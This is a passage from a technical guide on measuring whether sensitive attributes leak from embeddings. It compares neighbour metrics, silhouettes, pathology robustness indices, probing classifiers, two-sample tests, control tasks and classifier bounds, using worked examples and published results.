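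LISI depends on the neighbours' groups but not on the person's own, so it can detect a leak that the disagreement rate misses. Suppose half the people in an embedding have neighbours only from their own group, and the rest are arranged in a chessboard pattern, with neighbours only from the other group. The disagreement rate is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, which averages to 0.50, the chance level for two large equal groups. LISI is 1 for everybody because each person's neighbours all belong to a single group.

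Unlike assortativity, LISI has no built-in correction for group size. Perfect mixing gives about 1.34 in a population split 85–15, compared with 2 in an evenly split one. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* (Luecken, Büttner and colleagues, 2021) rescales the index to run from 0 to 1, so the 85–15 population would score only 0.34 even when perfectly mixed. The paper also reports the median over all neighbourhoods, which can hide a large problem. If 40% of people had neighbours from only one group and the other 60% had evenly mixed neighbours, the median would be the same as for perfect mixing. An auditor should compare the whole distribution with the one obtained under shuffled labels.

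### kBET: testing each neighbourhood

The k-nearest-neighbour batch effect test (kBET) compares the mix of groups in local neighbourhoods with the mix in the whole population. In *A test metric for assessing single-cell RNA-seq batch correction*, Büttner, Miao and colleagues count how many of the k nearest neighbours of randomly chosen points belong to each group, then apply a chi-squared test to each point's counts. The result is the share of tested points for which the test rejects good mixing. The software guide *K-nearest neighbour batch effect test (kBET)* describes a version that tests 10% of the points.

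The chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the groups. With groups of 900 and 100 and k = 50, a typical neighbourhood should contain 45 people from the larger group and 5 from the smaller. A neighbourhood of 35 and 15 gives 100/45 + 100/5 = 22.2, and one of 42 and 8 gives 2.0. The usual threshold for two groups is 3.84, so the test rejects only the first neighbourhood.

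In the rectangle, each person's four neighbours all come from one group, while the expected count is two from each. The statistic is therefore 4, and every test rejects. With k = 3, the statistic would be 3 and no test could reject, even though the groups are completely separated.

kBET needs no separate correction for group sizes because the expected counts already reflect them. It also responds equally to too many and too few neighbours from a person's own group, so it would detect the chessboard. But like the p-value of a permutation test, the rejection rate depends on the number of people counted as well as on the size of the leak. With two equal groups, the test rejects at k = 50 if at least 64% of the neighbours come from one group, and at k = 500 if at least 54.4% do.

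### The silhouette

The silhouette uses distances instead of neighbour counts. For each person, let a be the average distance to the other members of their group and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1. Values near 1 mean that the groups are far apart relative to their spread, and analysts usually take values near 0 to mean that the groups overlap.

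For every person in the rectangle, a = (4 × 0 + 5 × 84)/9 = 46.7 and b = (5 × 13 + 5 × 85)/10 = 49, which gives a silhouette of 0.05. The groups are completely separate, as the disagreement rate shows, but a silhouette this low suggests that they overlap. The rectangle's length contributes so much to both averages that the gap of 13 between the groups hardly matters. More people at each corner would raise the silhouette, but never above 0.14.

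Unlike neighbour scores, the silhouette reflects how far apart the groups are. If group B's corners were 130 units from group A's instead of 13, the disagreement rate would still be 0, but the silhouette would rise to 0.67. A wide gap matters if someone plans to hide the attribute by adding noise to the embedding, because a small amount of noise would not close it.

Statisticians designed the silhouette to judge clusters that an algorithm had found, and such clusters are usually compact. *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* (Rautenstrauch and Ohler, 2025) describes how biologists adapted it to batch labels by calculating 1 − |s|, so that a score of 1 should mean perfect mixing. The rectangle would score 0.95. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals that used silhouettes to judge batch removal. *Benchmarking histopathology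 foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) applies the idea to hospital labels and treats the lowest silhouette as the best result.

### Agreement between clusters and labels

Another approach is to run a clustering algorithm without the labels and check how well its clusters match them. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how often the clustering and the labels agree on whether a pair of points belongs together. It corrects for chance, so random labels give about 0 and a perfect match gives 1. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much a point's cluster reveals about its label, on a scale from 0 to 1.

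Both measures depend on the number of clusters. If an algorithm divides the rectangle into two clusters, it will separate the left end from the right. Each cluster will contain five people from each group, so the ARI is −0.06 and the NMI is 0. With four clusters, one for each corner, the ARI is 0.46 and the NMI is 0.67. Neither reaches 1, even though every cluster contains people from only one group, because both are lower when a group is split between clusters.

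| Measure for the 20 people | Value | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate, k = 4 | 0 | Completely separate |
| LISI, k = 4 | 1 | Completely separate |
| kBET rejection rate, k = 4 | 100% | No neighbourhood is well mixed |
| Silhouette | 0.05 | Overlapping |
| ARI, two clusters | −0.06 | Clusters unrelated to groups |
| ARI, four clusters | 0.46 | Clusters partly match groups |

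Cluster agreement is most useful when someone will cluster the embedding in practice. If a company divides its customers into segments, a high ARI for ethnicity means that the segments largely reproduce ethnic groups, although nobody used ethnicity to create them. Researchers have also used clustering tests to find gender in word embeddings after attempts to remove it.

*On metrics for subpopulation detection in single-cell and spatial omics data* compares many measures on 2,240 simulated datasets and, for general use, favours those computed on a neighbour graph. It argues that neighbour graphs avoid assumptions about the shape of the groups and do not depend on how finely an algorithm divides the data.

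### What the single-cell benchmarks found

Luecken and colleagues used all of these measures in scIB, a comparison of 16 integration methods on 13 tasks, with more than 1.2 million cells from 23 publications. They attempted 590 runs, counting different ways of preparing the data. Five of their 14 measures, including kBET, LISI and the silhouette, assessed batch removal, and the other nine assessed whether the methods preserved biological variation. The overall score gave 40% of the weight to batch removal and 60% to preserving biological variation.

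Removing batch effects often conflicted with preserving biological differences. Standardising the genes before integration improved batch removal in 79% of comparisons but lowered the biology scores in 72%. In the lung data, some batches came from the airways and others from the tissue where gas exchange occurs. Two methods merged the blood-vessel cells from both places, although these cells have different functions. Removing a sensitive attribute from an embedding can likewise remove useful information that is correlated with it.

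Integration did not always help. For gene activity, 85% of the integrated results scored better than the best result without integration, but for one type of data showing which parts of the genome are accessible, only 27% did.

The scIB scores are relative, because Luecken and colleagues rescaled every measure within each task so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1. If the best method left 80% of neighbourhoods badly mixed and the others did worse, it would still score 1 for that measure. The scores can help an auditor choose between methods, but they do not show that any method has removed the attribute.

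Luecken and colleagues calculated kBET and the silhouette separately for each cell type, because batches can contain different proportions of each type. Suppose T cells make up 80% of one batch and 20% of an equally large second batch, and the batches mix perfectly within each cell type. Neighbouring T cells then come from different batches 32% of the time, as expected from the 80–20 split, but well below the 50% expected by chance across all cells. A biologist would consider this integration a success, but the batch can still be recovered, because guessing it from the cell type alone gives a balanced accuracy of 80%.

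The same choice arises when an auditor scores ethnicity separately within each occupation. The separate scores show whether the embedding reveals more about ethnicity than occupation alone does, but only the score for everyone together shows whether neighbours reveal ethnicity at all. The auditor should therefore report both kinds of score.

Calculating the silhouette separately within each cluster can also correct it. In the rectangle, comparing only people at the same end gives a = 0 and b = 13, so every silhouette is 1 and the mixing score falls from 0.95 to 0. This works only if the analyst already knows which clusters to separate.

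#### When silhouettes preferred the worse embedding

Rautenstrauch and Ohler found that the silhouette could fail even within a single cell type. Because b covers only the nearest other group, a batch can get a perfect mixing score by overlapping with just one other batch. Suppose batches 1 and 2 overlap completely, as do batches 3 and 4, but the two pairs are far apart. Every silhouette is about 0, so the mixing score is about 1. A neighbour score detects the problem because only half of the neighbours come from a different batch, compared with the 75% expected by chance.

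They tested this on bone-marrow cells from a 2021 competition, using a subset of 24,704 cells from four donors at two sites. The cells differed more between sites than between donors within each site. They compared the data without integration with three increasingly successful integrations. The silhouette failed to rank the embeddings correctly and gave some embeddings with stronger batch effects better scores than some with weaker ones. The result was the same on the full set of 69,249 cells.

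On 584,944 lung cells, the silhouette ranked the embeddings correctly but gave them similar scores. On 51,367 breast cells, it reversed the order, rating the worst integration highest. LISI calculated within cell types, combined with the ARI for cell types, ranked the embeddings correctly in all the datasets. The ARI showed when a method had removed biological differences as well as differences between batches.

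Rautenstrauch and Ohler also corrected the silhouette by redefining b as the average distance to the cells of all other batches. In the example with four samples of equal size, suppose cells are on average 1 apart if they come from the same sample or from overlapping samples, and 10 apart otherwise. Then a = 1 and b = (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7, so the mixing score falls from 1 to 0.14.

This change makes no difference when there are only two groups, because the nearest other group is the only other group. The rectangle would still score 0.95 with straight-line distance. An auditor checking a binary attribute should therefore not rely on the repaired silhouette alone.

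### Hospital or tissue type: the robustness index

Pathologists have a similar problem with images of tissue. Foundation models learn from large collections of unlabelled images and produce embeddings that other programs use for diagnosis. Hospitals cut, stain and scan samples differently, and the models can pick up these differences along with signs of disease. The robustness index compares how strongly the hospital and the biology determine which images are neighbours in the embedding.

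De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) introduced the index in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They counted how many of each image's 50 nearest neighbours showed the same cancer type, added up the counts for all images, and divided by the corresponding total for neighbours from the same hospital. They used 2,000 small images covering five cancer types and five hospitals. Of ten foundation models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

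An embedding made of random numbers would have an index of about 1, higher than nine of the ten models, although it would be useless for diagnosis. This is because two random images in this dataset are about as likely to come from the same hospital as to show the same cancer type (about 21% in each case). The formula also includes neighbours from the same slide, which share both hospital and cancer type, so they add equally to both totals and pull the ratio towards 1.

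De Jong and colleagues also trained logistic regression classifiers on the embeddings. Across the ten models, these identified the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. The classifier for Virchow2 identified the hospital 95.7% of the time from a shorter version of the embedding, even though Virchow2 had the best robustness index.

The hospital also influenced diagnostic errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, De Jong and colleagues checked which hospitals the misleading neighbours came from. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same hospital as the misclassified image. If the hospital had no influence, the figure would have been 20%.

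#### The revised index

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, built a larger benchmark called PathoROB, with 20 models and a revised index. The new version ignores neighbours that match the image in both hospital and tissue type, or in neither, because they do not show which of the two matters more. It counts the neighbours with the same tissue type from another hospital, SO, and those with another tissue type from the same hospital, OS:

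robustness index = SO / (SO + OS).

If the images have 300 SO neighbours and 100 OS neighbours in total, the index is 0.75. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy.

The chance level of the revised index depends on the numbers of tissue types and hospitals. With four of each in equal proportions, random positions give 0.50. With two tissue types and five hospitals, they give 0.80, because a random neighbour is more likely to match the tissue type than the hospital. A score of 0.75 would be good in the first case but worse than random in the second.

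Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared the index with nearest-neighbour classifiers on 20,400 images of lymph-node tissue. The classifiers predicted either the hospital or whether the tissue contained a tumour. The table shows the balanced accuracies for six of the 20 pathology models and for DINOv2-B, a model of ordinary photographs included for comparison:

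| Model | Predicting hospital | Predicting tumour | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.927 | 0.983 | 0.842 |
| CONCHv1.5 | 0.913 | 0.971 | 0.774 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.664 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.375 |
| UNI | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.108 |
| Phikon | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.009 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.561 |

Across the 20 pathology models, the index and the accuracy of predicting the hospital gave nearly opposite rankings, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The index separates the models more clearly, since it ranges from 0.01 to 0.84 while the accuracies all lie above 0.91. But even for the model with the highest index, the hospital can be predicted from the embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 92.7%, so a high index is not evidence that the hospital cannot be recovered.

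The index also depends on how well the embedding represents tumours. CONCHv1.5 and DINOv2-B reveal the hospital about equally well, but CONCHv1.5 has a much higher index, probably because it represents tumours better. Similarly, if an auditor replaced the hospital with ethnicity and the tissue type with a diagnosis, a higher index could mean that the embedding contains less information about ethnicity or more about the diagnosis.

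Grisi and colleagues found another weakness: with k = 11, most images had only neighbours that the index ignores. The first neighbour that counted was typically about the 149th nearest. Just 10% to 46% of the images contributed to a model's score, and different models' scores depended on different images.

For each image, their alternative measure uses the five nearest neighbours of the same tissue type from other hospitals and the five nearest of the other tissue type from the same hospital. If d_SO and d_OS are the average distances to these two groups, respectively, the image's margin is (d_OS − d_SO)/(d_OS + d_SO). A positive margin means that the first group is closer on average. Virchow2 had one of the two highest median margins, but 12.9% of its images still had margins of zero or below, compared with 99.3% for Hibou-L.

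Both measures helped predict whether later classifiers would rely on the hospital. Grisi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect tumours on data in which tumours were increasingly concentrated in certain hospitals. When the test images came from hospitals represented in training, models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. The correlations for the robustness index were similar, at 0.86 to 0.92. For hospitals not represented in training, the correlations for the margin were weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85.

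Further training can raise the index. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains of 0.048 to 0.366 on PathoROB, with many models ending near 0.9 and losing little accuracy on tissue types. An auditor would need to train a new classifier on the changed embeddings to find out whether the hospital could still be recovered.

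### The same formula in individual fairness

The Laplacian also appears in research on individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar outputs. InFoRM, a framework that Jian Kang and colleagues proposed in 2020, takes a table of similarities between people and a column f of a model's outputs, such as credit scores. It calculates fᵀLf, the numerator of the 2005 Laplacian score, with the similarities as link weights. If a model gives each person several outputs, InFoRM calculates fᵀLf for each output and adds up the results.

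The formula involves no sensitive attribute, because f contains the model's outputs. A low total is desirable because it means that similar people get similar outputs.

A model can score perfectly on this measure and still discriminate. Suppose a lender approves everyone in group A of the rectangle and rejects everyone in group B. With k = 4, all links join people at the same corner, who receive the same decision, so the InFoRM total is 0 even though the approval rates are 100% and 0%. With k = 9, each person's neighbours also include the five members of the other group at the same end. This creates 50 links between people who receive different decisions, and the total rises to 50.

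## Probing: training a classifier to predict the attribute

Neighbour measures and silhouettes describe where the groups lie in an embedding. Training a probe to predict the attribute from the embedding is a more direct check, because that prediction is what an auditor worries about.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the embedding. Compute it once for everyone and leave the software that produces it unchanged.
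2. Split the people whose attribute is on record into a training set, a validation set and a test set, with no person in more than one.
3. Train several kinds of classifier on the training set, from logistic regression to nonlinear methods such as nearest neighbours, random forests and neural networks.
4. Compare them on the validation set and choose the best.
5. Run the chosen classifier once on the test set. Report its balanced accuracy or AUC with a confidence interval and the chance level.

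The chance level is 0.5 for the AUC. For balanced accuracy it is 1 divided by the number of groups, so 25% for four ethnic groups.

Step 3 includes nonlinear classifiers because a linear one can miss an attribute entirely, as the chest X-ray study by Kim and colleagues showed.

Using the validation set in step 4 to choose a classifier keeps chance from inflating the reported test accuracy. Suppose the embedding contains no information about the attribute, and 20 classifiers guess independently on 400 test people, half from each group. Their accuracies would have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and the best would average about 54.7%. An auditor who chose the classifier with the highest test accuracy would report a leak that did not exist.

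Most classifiers return a probability, and the usual cutoff of 50% fails when one group is small. In the first section's example of 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, the probability of B was 5% on the left and 30% on the right. With a cutoff of 50%, the classifier never predicts B, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. With a cutoff of 10%, B's share of the population, it predicts B on the right and its balanced accuracy rises to 72%. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) recommends adapting the cutoff for this reason.

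Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *DIKAIOS*, tried to infer sex and race from the outputs of models trained to be fair. With a cutoff of 0.5, the attack did little better than random guessing. They chose the cutoff on separate data instead, and their best attack outperformed earlier ones by up to 20% on average across five datasets. An auditor can set the cutoff on the validation set, or report the AUC, which needs no cutoff.

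The smaller group also causes most of the uncertainty. If a classifier is right for a share a₁ of the n₁ test people in one group and a₀ of the n₀ in the other, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is

½√(a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₀(1 − a₀)/n₀).

With the example's 1,000 people as the test set, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 77%. The 100 members of group B account for 94% of the variance. If people have several records each, the auditor should compute the interval by resampling people, keeping each person's records together.

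### Turning the result into a test of independence

A probe's accuracy of 55% may be due to a leak or to chance. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses a way to distinguish the two. The classifier two-sample test is used to determine whether two samples come from the same distribution. If the samples are the embeddings of two groups, this is the same as determining whether the attribute is recoverable.

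The test pools the two samples, labels each point with the sample it came from, and randomly splits the points into a training set and a test set. It then trains a classifier to predict the labels and measures its accuracy on the test set. If the samples are equally large and come from the same distribution, any classifier predicts each label correctly with probability ½. Its accuracy on n test points has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n).

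With 400 test people, the standard deviation is 2.5 points, so an accuracy of 55% is two standard deviations above chance and has a p-value of about 0.02. With 100 test people, the same accuracy has a p-value of about 0.16.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the power is approximately

Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²)),

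where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a significance level of 5%. A probe with a true accuracy of 55% would give a significant result 26% of the time with 100 test people, 64% with 400 and 94% with 1,000. With a small test set, a non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the attribute is absent.

More flexible classifiers can find more complicated patterns, but they need more training data, which leaves fewer people for the test. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the method as unsuitable for small datasets for this reason, and adds that counting right and wrong guesses reduces the test's statistical power. Using the AUC avoids part of that loss because it reflects how the classifier ranks people, not only which side of a cutoff they fall on.

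With enough data, the test can work well. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units to compare machine-learning papers from different subject areas. With 216 test examples, the test distinguished Bayesian papers from deep-learning papers in every run. When both samples consisted of Bayesian papers, it wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of runs.

When the groups differ in size, the auditor can keep the trained classifier's guesses, shuffle the true attribute values among the people in the test set many times, and recompute the balanced accuracy after each shuffle. This works like the permutation test for neighbour scores, and it is quick because the auditor doesn't have to retrain the classifier.

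A variant of the test handles age and other numeric attributes. The auditor pairs each person's embedding with their real age, then makes a second sample by shuffling the ages. If a classifier can distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, the embedding and age are dependent. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried this on points scattered around a cosine curve, where the ordinary correlation is close to zero. The variant could also detect the dependence in the earlier example, where one half of an embedding held only 50-year-olds and the other half held a mix of 20- and 80-year-olds.

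### What success and failure establish

If a probe clearly beats chance on people it was not trained on, the attribute is recoverable, because the probe itself recovers it. A probe may do no better than chance even when the attribute is recoverable, because it had too little training data or the wrong form, or because its training settled on a poor solution.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put the asymmetry into an inequality. They studied grammatical properties of words, but the mathematics is the same for a sensitive attribute S and an embedding Z:

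I(S; Z) ≥ H(S) − H_q(S | Z).

The left side is the mutual information between the attribute and the embedding. H(S) is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone sees the embedding, which is 1 bit for two groups of equal size. H_q(S | Z) is the probe's expected loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct attribute value.

A probe with a loss of 0.90 bits therefore shows, apart from sampling error, that the embedding contains at least 0.10 bits of information about the attribute. If a better probe has a loss of 0.80, the lower bound rises to 0.20, although the embedding is the same. A probe with a loss of 1.05 gives a lower bound of −0.05, which is uninformative because mutual information cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex it is.

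### The adversary that failed and the attacker that succeeded

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that a failed probe can be misleading. They trained neural networks to turn tweets into embeddings and use these to predict either whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. The sensitive attributes were the tweet author's race, gender and age, each with two values. The race labels came from a model that used the author's location and words, so they partly reflect dialect.

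During training, a second network, the adversary, learned to predict the attribute from the embedding, while the first network learned to produce embeddings that reduced the adversary's accuracy. The two groups were equally large, so chance was 50%. On the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to 49.0%, so the removal appeared complete.

Elazar and Goldberg then froze the embedding and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture and on the same tweets. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. On 166,000 further tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the accuracy was 59.7%. The attacker also beat the adversary in the other settings, where the adversary's accuracy was again about 50%:

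| Task | Attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training reduced the leak, but the adversary's score did not show how much remained. This is probably because the adversary trained on an embedding that kept changing to defeat it, while the attacker trained on a fixed one. By the bound in the first section, even an accuracy of 56% allows a gap of 12 percentage points between the groups in some later decision.

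Stronger adversaries did not solve the problem. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, gave the adversary more weight in training, and used several at once. Training against five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy for race on the sentiment task to 54.8%, compared with 57.4% for two. With ten adversaries, or with too much weight on one, the network stopped learning the sentiment task.

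### Whether the leak extends to new people

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments. They objected that the original training and evaluation tweets were random parts of a single dataset of only 436 users, with up to 1,000 tweets each, so a probe could score well by learning quirks of that sample.

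The attacker was tested on 10,000 held-out tweets by people who did not appear in the training set. After adversarial training, it predicted gender with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5%, both significantly above chance. However, the tweets may come from rather few people, which would make the results less certain than the number of tweets suggests.

On tweets by 100 authors from outside the dataset, the attacker predicted gender with 52.6% accuracy, which is not significantly above chance. On blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, nearly all the accuracies were close to 50%, though age on blogs reached 55.1%. Attackers trained on embeddings learned without adversarial training also mostly failed on new data. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leak was specific to the original sample and would not bias the model's decisions on new data.

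The experiment shows only that the rule a probe learned from one set of tweets did not work elsewhere. A probe trained on blogs might have found a different rule that works for blogs, but nobody tried one. Barrett and colleagues also did not repeat the experiments on race, where the leak after adversarial training had been largest.

Probe results can differ greatly between datasets and models, as they did for the brain scans in the first section, so the probe should be trained and tested separately for each population, on people like those whose records the embedding will represent.

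### Control tasks and description length

Researchers who study language models have the opposite worry, that a probe succeeds too easily. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the embeddings of a language model called ELMo. High accuracy might mean that ELMo represents grammar, or ELMo might represent only which word it is, and the probe could learn each word's part of speech from the training data.

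To measure the second possibility, they invented control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the accuracy on the real task and on the control task is the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
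|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels, but it was far better at memorising random ones. Hewitt and Liang recommend choosing probes with high selectivity, meaning that they are much more accurate on real labels than on random ones.

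*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. In its setup, Alice knows everyone's embedding and label, Bob knows only the embeddings, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The message is shorter when a probe can predict the labels more easily.

In the online code, which is the simpler version to compute, Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, she and the receiver train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. Suppose there are 800 people in two groups, and the blocks contain 100, 100, 200 and 400 people. The first block takes 1 bit per person, because the probe has no labels to train on yet. If the later blocks take 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 bits per person, the total is 100 + 80 + 140 + 240 = 560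 bits. For another embedding, the later blocks might take 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 bits per person, for a total of 620 bits. The probe ends up equally good on both embeddings, but it needs more examples to learn from the second.

Description length separated real from random labels much more clearly than accuracy did. On one layer of ELMo, a neural network was 97.5% accurate on the real part-of-speech labels and 91.9% accurate on the random ones, but the online code took 96,000 bits for the real labels and 515,000 bits for the random ones. On the lowest layer, the network was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the real labels was still shorter.

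*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) applies the online code to demographic attributes. An auditor who does this should account for group size. If the groups have 900 and 100 people and Bob knows these sizes, Alice can send the labels in 0.47 bits per person without using the embedding. A code of that length is therefore not evidence of a leak.

### Whether the worry applies to leakage

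Pimentel and colleagues reject Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a probe learning the task and an embedding encoding the property, arguing that a probe can only use information that the embedding contains. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defend the distinction as valid in information theory. They also find that Hewitt and Liang's method of choosing probes gives very similar results to the one Pimentel and colleagues propose.

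The dispute mostly disappears for leakage, because the auditor is asking whether the attribute can be recovered, not what the model has understood. Suppose an embedding reveals people's postcodes, and a probe learns from the training data which ethnic group is most common in each. The probe might also do well if each postcode were assigned a random label, so its selectivity could be low. But anyone with the embedding and some labelled records could train the same probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining AI models, warns that low selectivity leaves open whether a probe relied on spurious features. In an audit, such a feature is still a leak if it predicts ethnicity for new people.

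The same reasoning applies to the control functions that Pimentel and colleagues propose. A control function reduces the embedding to something simpler, such as the word's identity, and the "gain" is the extra information about the property in the full embedding. They found that embeddings from the language model BERT contained at most 12% more information about the grammatical relations between words than the control did. A gain that small might disappoint a linguist, but if the control were postcode and the property were ethnicity, it would only mean that most of the embedding's information about ethnicity came through the postcode.

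Control tasks are still useful for finding mistakes in an audit. If records of the same person appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can memorise that person's attribute in training and reproduce it in testing. To check for this, the auditor can assign each person a random label and train the probe to predict it. If the split is correct, the probe should do no better than chance on the test set, because it was not trained on anyone in that set. A higher score means that the two sets share people or duplicate records.

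A control can also show how an attribute leaks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes the internal states of language models at successive positions in a chain of reasoning. Since position alone could predict the label, the paper trains control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they had learned more than the position. An auditor with data from several hospitals could likewise shuffle ethnicity within each hospital. If the real probe did no better than the control, the embedding would still reveal ethnicity, but apparently only through the hospital.

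Description length indicates how many labelled examples someone would need to exploit a leak. A company with 200 labelled customers could exploit only a leak that is easy to learn. A report can show this simply by giving the probe's accuracy for several training set sizes.

### An AUC of 0.61 is not chance

Papers sometimes treat a probe's poor performance as proof that the attribute is gone. In *DualFair*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2023) train embeddings so that each group has the same distribution. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict gender from the finished embeddings of the UCI Adult census records, with a test AUC of 0.61. They describe gender as difficult to classify and infer that "sensitive information was avoided in the process of creating the embedding".

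An AUC of 0.61 is too far above 0.5 to be explained by chance. The test set contained a third of the 48,842 records, or about 16,300. If a third of those people were women, shuffled labels would give AUCs with a standard deviation of about 0.005, so 0.61 is more than 20 standard deviations above 0.5.

The result also sets a minimum for how unequally someone could treat the groups by using the probe. Let J be the largest difference, over all cutoffs, between the shares of the two groups that score above the cutoff. The AUC is at most ½ + J − J²/2, so an AUC of 0.61 requires a J of at least about 0.12. A decision rule based on this probe could therefore accept one gender at a rate about 12 percentage points higher than the other. If the two groups' scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, the largest difference would be about 16 points.

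DualFair did make income predictions more equal. A classifier using its embedding had a gender gap of 2.9 points, compared with 19.3 for logistic regression on the original data. But that classifier was not trained to separate the genders, and another user might train one to do so. Logistic regression is also the weakest of the usual probes, so a nonlinear one might have had a higher AUC. The result suggests that DualFair reduced the gender information in the embedding, but not that it removed it.

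### Bounds on every possible classifier

To show that an attribute is nearly unrecoverable, an auditor needs an upper limit on how well any classifier could predict it. *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries* (Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, the lowest loss a neural network with one hidden layer of k units can achieve on the data is close to the lowest loss any classifier could achieve on the whole population. If the network's lowest loss is high, every classifier's loss on the population must be high too, so the failure of this one limited probe can provide the limit the auditor needs.

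The conditions are hard to verify. Training must find the network's best settings, which it often does not. The bound also depends on the Barron constant, which is large if the function to be learned varies rapidly. The network's approximation error is at most proportional to this constant divided by √k, so halving that limit takes four times as many units. The constant depends on the true distribution, which the auditor does not know. Diaz and colleagues also acknowledge that their bounds are not tight.

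Another approach is to design the embedding so that the limit on any classifier's accuracy is easy to calculate. In Fair Normalizing Flows, Balunović and colleagues train a separate encoder for each group. Each encoder is a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, so every point in the embedding corresponds to exactly one input for each group. If the distribution of the inputs is known, a standard formula gives each group's exact density at every point of the embedding. The best possible classifier picks the group with the higher density. Its balanced accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the statistical distance between the two groups' embeddings, and training minimizes Δ.

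A one-dimensional example shows how this works and why it depends on accurate estimates of each group's distribution. Suppose incomes are estimated to be spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group 0 and from 0 to 2 in group 1. One encoder leaves group 0's incomes unchanged, and the other halves group 1's. If the estimates are right, both groups are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Δ is 0 and no classifier can exceed 50% balanced accuracy. But if 60% of group 1 actually has incomes below 1, then after halving, 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 0 lie below 0.5. A classifier that guesses "group 1" below 0.5 and "group 0" elsewhere has a balanced accuracy of 55%, which is above the calculated limit of 50%.

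The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the distributions are estimated. Balunović and colleagues report that limits computed from estimates also held for the classifiers they trained on real data. This is encouraging, but it again tests only particular classifiers. Choosing the encoder also requires knowing each person's group, so an organisation that does not collect the sensitive attribute cannot use the method.

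FARE, the method of Jovanović and colleagues described in the first section, avoids estimating densities by allowing only a limited number of embedding values. It sorts people with a decision tree, a series of questions about their features, and assigns the same embedding to everyone who reaches the same end point, or cell. In one example with six cells, all graduates older than 24 who work in science, business or management share the same embedding. The tree uses questions that help predict the outcome while keeping the groups mixed within each cell.

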